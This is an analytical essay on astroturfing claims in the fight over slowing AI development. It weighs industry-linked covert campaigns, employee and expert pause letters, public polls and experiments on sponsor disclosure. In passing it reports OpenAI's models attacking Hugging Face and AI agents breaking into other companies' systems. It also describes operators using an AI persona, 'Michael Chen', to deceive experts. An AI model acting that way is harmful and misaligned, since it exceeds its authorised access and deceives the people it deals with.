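Part of the case against Build American AI rests on who shared the accounts' posts. Almost all the amplification came from people affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, and from OpenAI's Jason Kwon, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The group campaigns against the industry, and its account doesn't establish that Kwon or Vlasto shared the violent posts. Sharing is also weak evidence of who owns an account, since people often share anonymous jokes they like.

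Build American AI then removed most of the doubt by admitting the connection. According to Transformer, it described the accounts as "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor". This campaign therefore has the firmest link to Leading the Future's network of any covert campaign covered here, although it remains unclear who approved the posts.

The parody defence is only partly convincing. The dryer lint is hard to take seriously, and satirists often imitate the people they mock. But parody works only if readers can recognise it, and a picture of a rifle with a threatening caption looks much like a real threat. The account also hid its sponsor, so readers couldn't know that the supposed activist worked for the other side.

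### Payments to influencers

Build American AI's campaign among online creators came to light because its agency offered money to Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in influencers and politics, to warn her followers about Chinese AI. She described the campaign in Wired in May 2026. The marketing agency SM4 was running it for Build American AI, and agencies were offering creators, for example, $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety.

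The client was easy to identify because an employee of the agency named it. The videos did not attack pause groups directly, but fear of China is one of the main arguments against slowing down AI. OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support. That statement covers only OpenAI itself, not others who may have paid. It is less clear how many creators accepted, and how many of them named Build American AI in their videos.

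Investigators without such a source sometimes compare wording instead. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* reports that Johnston's publication, Model Republic, noticed prominent right-wing influencers attacking a bill on AI chip exports in the same language, with the same typing errors. Shared errors are strong evidence of a common text, because people writing independently rarely make identical mistakes, but they don't show who wrote the text or whether anybody paid for it. Johnston also found pornographic bot accounts boosting posts from groups linked to Leading the Future. This is weaker evidence, because anyone can buy such a service, including an opponent who wants to embarrass those groups.

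Build American AI's supporter list raises a different issue, because its supporters may well be real. The group boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google's and Meta's advertising data to estimate that it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 recruiting them, or roughly a dollar each. Advertising for supporters is normal, and the Future of Life Institute does it too. But the word "grassroots" is misleading because it suggests that people organised themselves.

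### How close these campaigns were to OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which headlines often call "OpenAI's super PAC". Lehane helped to set it up, but told Wired that he had not been involved in its daily operations or given it feedback since the launch. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that groups campaigning on AI should "not use tactics like astroturfing".

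OpenAI says Brockman's donations were personal, but he told Wired that they served OpenAI's mission, which makes the distinction less convincing. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional staff routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants, so the company may benefit from the network's influence without giving it orders. There is also one piece of evidence that OpenAI gave money directly. Obsolete reported that Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied this. Leamer was well placed to know, but he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, its president, as many people in Washington do.

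There is strong evidence that senior OpenAI figures helped to create and fund the network. The evidence that OpenAI itself paid into it is much weaker, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI ordered the fake reporter, the "Doomer" account or the offers to influencers. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a page that urges politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, lists all three among things the super PAC has "allegedly" done. That qualifier matters most for Acutus, because Leading the Future's funding of it is still only inferred.

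### The same standard for both sides

Comparing these cases fairly with those alleged against the safety movement means asking of each whether the audience could know who the sponsor was, whether the speaker was a real person expressing a view under their true identity, and whether the sponsor dictated the message.

| Case | Was the sponsor hidden? | Was the speaker real? | Was the message dictated? |
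|---|---|---|---|
| Acutus | Yes | No, "Michael Chen" was invented | Probably: operators gave the AI its topics and background |
| "Jonathan Doomer" | Yes, until the admission | No | Yes, a vendor ran the account |
| Build American AI's influencers | Unclear for individual videos | Yes | The theme was; the exact wording is unclear |
| Jacob Coxon | Unknown, since it is unclear who paid his publicists | Yes | No sign of it |
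| Creators funded by the Future of Life Institute | Not for the scheme; unclear for individual videos | Yes | No sign of it |
| PauseAI | No, it announced its main funder | Yes | No sign of it |

Acutus and "Jonathan Doomer" are worse than anything documented on the safety side because they deceived people about who was speaking as well as who was paying. Someone who learns that a rich donor funds a real activist can still question the activist and judge the answers. Nobody could do that with "Michael Chen", and the experts who answered his emails did not know they were helping a machine write an article.

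The two influencer schemes are much more alike. Both paid real creators to discuss a subject the sponsor cared about, and it is unclear how often viewers learned who was paying. A video from either scheme would be astroturf if the payment were hidden. Build American AI seems to have prescribed more of the message, since its agency pitched a particular view of China, while the Future of Life Institute chooses among creators' own proposals.

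The number of scandals on each side is a poor measure of how much deception there has been. Lorenz learned of the influencer campaign because an agency happened to contact her, and Johnston could study Acutus because its operators left their database open. More careful operators on either side might never have been caught.

The industry network's misconduct is also not evidence that the safety movement is innocent. A fake account on X has no bearing on who paid Coxon's publicists. OpenAI's demand for critics' donor lists looks hypocritical when its president finances a network whose nonprofit arm need not name its donors, but that doesn't establish who funds Encode. Rejecting the charge of astroturfing solely because an astroturfer makes it would be the genetic fallacy, since both sides could be running covert campaigns.

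An accuser's deception matters when the accusation rests on the accuser's word. An Acutus article that quotes an unnamed source about PauseAI deserves almost no weight, but a tax return it cited would be no less reliable for appearing there. The "Doomer" account also makes anonymous posts less useful as evidence about the movement, because a violent message from a supposed activist may come from an opponent's contractor. That doubt doesn't apply to the posts of the man accused of attacking Altman's home, because reporters traced them to a real person.

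## Interviews, surveys and polls

Most people who sign pause letters give their real names, so researchers can ask them why they signed. Pollsters can also ask the public whether AI development should slow down. The answers are the most direct evidence of what people believe, provided they know their own reasons and are willing to give them.

### Why experts signed the 2023 letter

In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signatories of the first pause letter for a course paper (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Thirty-seven replied, and the students interviewed 21 of them.

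Almost none had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed, and some thought a halt was the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Others favoured a halt. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought that stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 because he considered even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity too high.

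Every signatory who replied thought companies were developing AI too fast. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield hoped it would reach regulators, since a thousand signatures alone would change nothing. The respondents' worries included misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. A large majority of them did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe.

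By a strict test, some of these signatures were insincere, because a reader would assume that Vardi and Baeza-Yates wanted what the letter asked for. Yet there is no sign that anyone paid them. Their names gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credibility, and signing brought publicity to their own concerns, which were real but often different from FLI's. The list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that experts in 2023 feared extinction or wanted a six-month pause, but better evidence that they wanted the companies to slow down.

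The study has weaknesses. Three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply, and the sample includes only signatories, so it leaves out experts who refused to sign. The authors sympathised with the signatories and let interviewees approve how the paper represents them, which guards against misquotation but also lets interviewees present their reasons more favourably. The written questionnaire did not ask about financial interests.

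People may also be wrong about their own motives. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers heavily favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A signatory could similarly cite the danger of misinformation, and do so sincerely, but have actually signed because a respected colleague's name was on the list.

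A survey of a whole field avoids the bias of asking only signatories. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even so, the respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

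The researchers took part in both studies before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems or written most of a laboratory's code, and some may have changed their minds since.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a short signed statement, is more recent evidence of what people in the industry think. It argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that there is "a real risk" of losing control of the resulting systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Nolan reported that it followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which had alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

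The open letter's wording made it easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praises the drafters for writing about "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, for asking for preparation rather than immediate action, and for not spelling out the threat of extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments thezvi reproduces, considered this "softpedaling". He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of models escaping from test environments, while signatories could take it to mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but thinks the extra signatures justified it.

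#### Who signed

An unofficial copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from 28 July, the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August, and the count later reached 1,386.

Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, estimated that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's on the first evening. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough. Google DeepMind's is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other divisions, such as cloud computing. Many employees may never have been invited to sign, so those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff.

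Besides researchers, the signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, who may know little more than an outsider about how fast AI research is speeding up. They also include Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic. He comments that models do more of his team's work every month and have greatly sped it up. His opinion on automated research deserves more weight than a salesperson's, even though each counts as one signature.

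#### Organisers and money

The tech workers' letter names no organiser. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions "support from" two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* calls them the organisers. OpenAI endorsed the letter, even though Encode is one of the groups whose donors it tried to identify with subpoenas in 2025.

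Somebody certainly coordinated the effort, because getting more than 1,100 signatures on the first day must have taken preparation. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon wrote that he had signed with his real name, but "PTF people decided it's cooler if I'm roon". PTF presumably stands for the letter's title, which would mean a team was deciding how names should appear.

It is unclear who paid for that team's work. A website and a sign-up form cost little, so the sponsor need not be rich. The employees could have written every word themselves. Reporters knew about the two nonprofits on the day of publication, so their involvement was hardly secret. Still, a letter that asks a government to act should name its organisers on the same page.

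#### Checking the signatures

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the 1,273 people who had signed by then as "verified", but it is unclear how anyone verified them. Some petition sites ask signatories to help assess other signatures. Emailing signatories at their work addresses would be a better test for a letter restricted to employees.

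The first pause letter shows why such checks matter. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that it had gained more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, but FLI's total is now 31,810, perhaps because FLI removed names it could not confirm. False names are less of a problem for the employees' letter. Anthropic publicly confirmed that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and any other prominent person could have denied a forged signature within hours. Outsiders can't check the 267 anonymous signatures on the first day's list, but the list also had 867 named signatories.

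#### Reasons and stakes

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories explained in public comments why they signed, and their reasons differ almost as much as those of the 2023 signatories. David Clyde of OpenAI is "quite afraid of all paths" that don't include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants America to keep its lead.

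Two of the comments raise suspicions that opponents of pause campaigns share. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" and said he firmly opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that many pause proposals would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. He signed partly because he hopes early work will produce a mechanism without that flaw.

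The signatories wrote much less in their comments about their own finances, a significant omission because many of them own shares or options in their employers, and Anthropic was less than four months from going public. Swante Scholz of Google came closer than most to discussing his own position when he wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

The anonymous signatories could not have been seeking fame or flattering their managers, because nobody would know that they had signed. Some may have feared trouble at work, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. That endorsement made it fairly safe for employees of the two companies to sign openly, so the signatures of those who did are better evidence that they agreed with the letter than that they were brave.

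Jacob Coxon is also on the list of first-day signatories, so he signed a public warning about the speed of AI development six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. This makes it less likely that a publicist invented his concern for the resignation, though it doesn't show who arranged his interviews.

### What the public thinks

Critics who call the pause campaigns astroturf often imply that few ordinary people would want AI to slow down unless somebody had paid to persuade them. Polls are much better at measuring how many people want a slowdown than at showing whether paid campaigning persuaded them.

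The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own poll three days before its October 2025 statement. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted developers to wait until superhuman AI is proved safe and controllable, or never to build it. A campaign group can choose its questions and which answers to advertise, so readers need to compare this result with polls by organisations that have no stake in a pause.

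The closest comparisons are about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a figure of 63% for February 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gave 64% for a September poll by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% from a survey by YouGov and The Economist. Two other polls used different questions. The one described in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) offered a choice between careful and rapid development, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether progress had been faster than people expected.

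| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proved safe and controllable, or never |
| Fox News, from Balara | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
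| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Americans | Is AI developing faster than you expected? | 51% faster, 38% as expected, 8% not as fast |
| YouGov, from Tech Newsday | May 2026 | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, about 25% about right, 8% too slowly |

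The questions in the table are summaries, since the pollsters used longer wordings.

The independent polls show that unease about the pace of AI extends beyond a paid fringe. The majority in the AP-NORC poll included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, which makes the sample more reliable than a petition or a panel of volunteers.

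However, these polls do not confirm FLI's result, even though the 64% figure appears in both FLI's poll and AP-NORC's. Someone can think chatbots are spreading too quickly through schools without having any opinion about superhuman AI, and someone enthusiastic about today's products might want superintelligence banned.

#### How wording moves the figure

FLI's question includes a condition that is hard to reject, since few people would want a company to build superhuman AI before anyone knows whether it is safe. A question that mentioned delayed medical advances or Chinese competition might get less support. In the full survey report (Future of Life Institute, 2025), nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least a third must therefore have supported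 both. Many of them were probably endorsing caution in general without choosing between the two policies, though someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* drew that distinction in September 2026 and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is closer to Team Human's demand for a global slowdown than to FLI's call for a prohibition, although FLI would reply that it wants to stop only superintelligence. The result is also a reason not to count everyone who answers "too quickly" as a supporter of a pause.

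Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), overstated the results of its poll. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The same announcement reports that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, and he seems to have subtracted that figure from 100. That would count everyone who was undecided or wanted modest regulation as an opponent of the race. FLI's 64% figure is fairer to quote.

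In the Fox News poll, only two in ten voters chose rapid AI development, even though the poll described it as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" development is a mild demand that most AI companies say they already meet, so the 80% who chose it include many people who would oppose a pause.

#### Whether campaigns created the concern

The polls show no sign of a large increase in public concern about the speed of AI during 2026, when the campaigns got their largest audiences. The attack on Hugging Face, the employees' letter and Coxon's thread all came between Pew's poll in February and AP-NORC's in September, but the share saying "too quickly" rose by only one percentage point. The two polls are not strictly comparable. Pew reported that 16% were not sure, while AP-NORC's published shares leave room for only about 3% without an opinion. Among people who chose one of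 the three speeds, "too quickly" fell from 75% to about 66%, but the different questions could easily have caused that fall.

Longer trends don't settle the matter either. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The improvement followed the first pause letter, which counts against the idea that the letter frightened the public. Attitudes cooled after FLI had greatly increased its spending, which David Sacks could cite in support of his theory. But by then young people had also heard much more about losing jobs to AI and had more experience of the technology. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use was growing even as views of AI leaned negative, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the unease.

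In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting American workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. CBS News reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking, but these findings are compatible because people can worry about such harm and still care more about their jobs.

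The polls make it more believable that real people would join a pause campaign without payment, but broad support doesn't show who started a campaign. Protests can be genuine or staged by a sponsor, whether or not the cause is popular. Checking whether people joined unpaid requires membership records and accounts.

### How many people take part in PauseAI

The movement is small, with about 600 members in PauseAI's newsletter and 300 marchers in London, whereas 64% of American adults is more than 150 million people. Most causes have far more sympathisers than activists, so the gap is not suspicious, but PauseAI cannot claim to have organised the public's unease about AI.

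Nobody outside the group has checked the membership figure, and its meaning depends on what someone must do to count as a member. But a sponsor trying to fake a mass movement would probably have claimed more than 600.

Protests are better evidence than membership lists because journalists can attend them and talk to people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* includes a press photograph of demonstrators in San Francisco on 11 July 2026 behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race". They marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The photograph shows that people came, but not how many, who organised or paid for the march, or whether the protesters belonged to PauseAI.

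PauseAI's future membership figures will need more careful interpretation. The organisation plans to fund new local groups, pay experts in marketing and community organising, and experiment with social media advertisements. People who join through an advertisement can be as sincere as anyone else, but if advertising brings in most of the new members, growth will partly reflect PauseAI's budget, much of which has come from FLI. Counting the people who volunteer regularly or pay a subscription would better show how much of PauseAI would survive without its main donor.

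## Experiments on sponsorship and credibility

Experiments can test whether people who want AI to slow down would trust a warning less if they knew who had paid for it, which polls of support for a slowdown don't show. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same message and vary what each group learns about its source. Most of these experiments measure what makes an audience believe a speaker. Only a few measure what makes a speaker reliable, because researchers must know the right answer to check the speaker's advice against it.

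### What hidden sponsorship does to an audience

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on whether corporate front groups persuade people. They recruited 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest and used three real groups: the National Wetlands Coalition, Citizens for Better Medicare and Keep America Beautiful. In the researchers' view, each group's name suggested that it supported a public cause, but the group opposed government action to advance that cause.

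Every student initially favoured government action on the issue. A week later, 116 of them read a general warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an irrelevant article. In the third week, they all read a press release from one of the groups. In the fourth, they read a news story that exposed the group and named Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola as a corporate sponsor.

| Average score, from 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
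|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, students without a warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support for government action, students with a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

Pfau and colleagues concluded that exposing a front group "totally negates" its influence, but they averaged students who had been warned about front groups with students who hadn't. The unwarned students lost 0.38 points of support and regained only 0.14 after the exposure, just over a third of the loss. Their results are a better guide to real life, where few people get a warning first.

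Exposure left both the front groups and their sponsors less credible than they had started, and did much less to repair people's opinions. If the same holds for AI, revealing who paid Jacob Coxon's publicists would hurt Coxon and the payer more than it would change anyone's mind about AI.

The experiment cannot show how much disguising the sponsor mattered, because no students read the same press release under Exxon-Mobil's name. The arguments alone may have changed students' opinions. The effect was also small, with the press release accounting for about 2% of the variation in support. It may be even smaller outside the experiment, because students' political opinions change more easily than older people's and the researchers made sure the students read every message.

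The advance warning gave modest protection, even though the researchers attributed it to an invented organisation, Citizens for Corporate Responsibility. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning also made participants harder to persuade when they read it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views.

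In *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Charles Cho and colleagues found that people who used the websites of fake grassroots ("astroturf") organisations became less certain about the causes of global warming, and about humanity's part in it, than people who used genuine grassroots sites. But the two kinds of site also made opposing arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disguising the sponsor from the effect of the arguments. It shows that arguments casting doubt can make people less certain, and they would probably do so under an oil company's own name too.

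In three experiments, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015, *Attacks without Consequence?*) showed people an attack advertisement and varied only its sponsor. Candidates did better when a party ran the attack for them than when they ran it themselves, and better still when an independent group ran it. The same message can therefore work better under another organisation's name.

### What happens when the audience sees the donors

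Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky earlier tested donor disclosure in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013). According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), 1,213 people watched a real advertisement by American Crossroads, a super PAC, attacking a Senate candidate in Missouri. The advertisement was less effective on people who then saw a simple list of the five largest donors and the sums they gave. A news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect, but an article about donors' names being kept secret reduced the advertisement's effect more than the list did.

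A larger follow-up weakened both findings. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) had 2,020 paid online participants read about an imaginary state senate race and watch an ad attacking the incumbent. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale regardless of the disclaimer. Only 16% of participants then said they would vote for him.

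Naming donors who had given millions reduced the damage slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount compared with an advertisement with no disclaimer. A statement that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" made no difference. The researchers suggest that viewers may have missed this subtle cue. Dowling and colleagues call a top-donor disclaimer "a viable strategy" for reformers, which is more than these results support.

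The donors in the follow-up were also fictional, so participants could know nothing about the motives of "Ted Clayton" or "Telanova Technologies". If the names put them off, they were reacting to large sums of money in general. People who hear that a tycoon funds a pause campaign may react the same way without learning anything about whether the campaign is right.

Disclosure probably matters even less once people have heard both sides. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, showed 327 students advertisements about real Californian ballot measures, some with a line naming a credible funder. Some students first read a newspaper editorial that argued the other way. The editorial changed support for the measure in every case, while the funder's name had a small and inconsistent effect. In related experiments, Lesenyie found that a disclaimer giving only the campaign group's name was mostly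 no better than no disclaimer.

Given these findings, PauseAI has little to fear from announcing that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds it. A campaign caught hiding its sponsor would lose more, at least if the press covered the secrecy at length. But hiding the sponsor can help if nobody finds out, so an unscrupulous campaign might take the risk.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

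*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, 1966) showed that what an audience believes about a speaker's motive can strongly affect how persuasive the speaker is. Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a respected public official about how tough the courts should be. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts.

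Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) explained this in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* by distinguishing two biases that a listener might suspect. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but will not tell it, perhaps to please an audience. A speaker with a knowledge bias says what he believes, but his background has distorted his view. In their experiment, participants read a political candidate's speech about an environmental dispute. Candidates who took the position that their background or audience made unlikely seemed less biased and persuaded more participants.

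Newer work on political rumours supports the general result. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false claim that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. A Republican politician's denial was especially effective, because Republicans had a political reason to let the rumour spread.

An AI researcher who resigns and condemns the industry has the same advantage as the criminal who asked for stricter courts, and so does Steve Bannon when he signs a statement alongside liberal academics. Campaigners have good reason to recruit such people, whether or not the campaigners are right.

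The distinction between the two biases applies to the dispute over the pause campaigns. Opponents who call the campaigns a racket are alleging reporting bias. Evidence that the activists are sincere, such as years of unpaid work, counters that allegation but doesn't rule out knowledge bias. Someone who has spent a decade among people who expect AI to kill everyone may hold an honest but badly calibrated view, and so may someone who has spent it among investors in AI companies.

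Whether speakers argue against their own interests is a better guide for listeners than how confident they sound, but the experiments don't show that speakers who do so are right more often. The researchers wrote the messages and assigned them to speakers, so the criminal's arguments were no truer when he was asking for a longer sentence. Listeners can also misjudge a speaker's interests, as the people who took Coxon's resignation for an advertisement for Anthropic may have done.

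### Disclosure can make advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore measured how much people believed advice and how reliable it was in the same experiment. They divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing their value accurately. Advisers could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

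Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested an average of about $16 a jar. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made worse guesses and earned less than estimators who didn't know about it.

The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers may feel that a listener who has been warned deserves less protection, and they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Either could apply to a campaigner who announces a sponsor and then overstates the danger, or to a company that discloses its commercial interest before recommending rules that suit it.

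Those advisers, however, could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict tended to turn it down and gave less biased advice. Public campaigners are more like the advisers in this study, since a group like FLI can decide whose money to accept. Unlike the students with the coin jars, they also have reputations to protect and opponents who check their figures. Disclosure is still worth demanding, but it is not a sign that the advice is sound.

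### The funding effect in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of whether funding goes with favourable conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gathered 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would.

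The industry-funded studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias therefore probably enters elsewhere. For example, a company could test its drug against a weak rival or leave disappointing results unpublished. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies.

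This applies best to research that campaigners commission, such as FLI's 2025 poll. Max Tegmark overstated that poll's results, much as some studies in the Cochrane review drew conclusions that went beyond their results. Research by AI companies deserves the same suspicion. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an analysis by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also criticises a paper on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that regulation might affect.

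The medical figures apply much less well to advocacy itself. A drug trial can come out either way, so a reviewer can count how often the results favour the sponsor. PauseAI exists to call for a pause and would do so whoever paid its staff. Funding affects which advocates can afford to work full-time and how many people hear them, but advocacy has no rate of favourable conclusions to compare.

A drug company makes money when a trial favours its product, but nobody has identified a comparable profit for FLI from a ban on superintelligence. A funder can also want a conclusion for ideological reasons, and may choose researchers who already agree with it. But a 34% difference would be a reason to discount a sponsored claim, not to reject it, since many industry-funded trials are correct when they report that a drug works.

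### Scientists, executives and activists as messengers

Few experiments have directly compared how different messengers affect people's views of AI, and the clearest one concerns AI's environmental impact. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative text attributed to a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from -100 to 100. Negative texts lowered the rating by 30 points when attributed to a news outlet and by 28 when attributed to a scientist. Positive texts raised it by 20 to 21 points with either source.

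Brodeur and colleagues found that the content mattered far more than the messenger, who made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI. But the messengers they tested were scientists and journalists, who both seem to have fairly little personal stake in this subject. They did not test a chief executive with shares to sell or an activist.

In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, voters responded to quotations from people with clearer stakes. They agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, followed by Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of the industry, and least with the investor Marc Andreessen. Sixty per cent agreed with the Pope that AI's builders should "cultivate moral discernment". Since each man said something different, voters may have agreed with the Pope because of his words rather than his authority,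 especially as few people seem likely to oppose moral discernment.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. This could make an AI researcher's warning less persuasive, or it could make it more persuasive because people already suspect that the field is causing problems.

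Focus groups offer weaker evidence about which warnings work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. The consultancy reports that one argument for safety rules worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The argument moved from current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and then to catastrophe. The consultancy did not randomly assign participants to different messages, so the finding is a useful hint for campaigners but does not measure the argument's effect.

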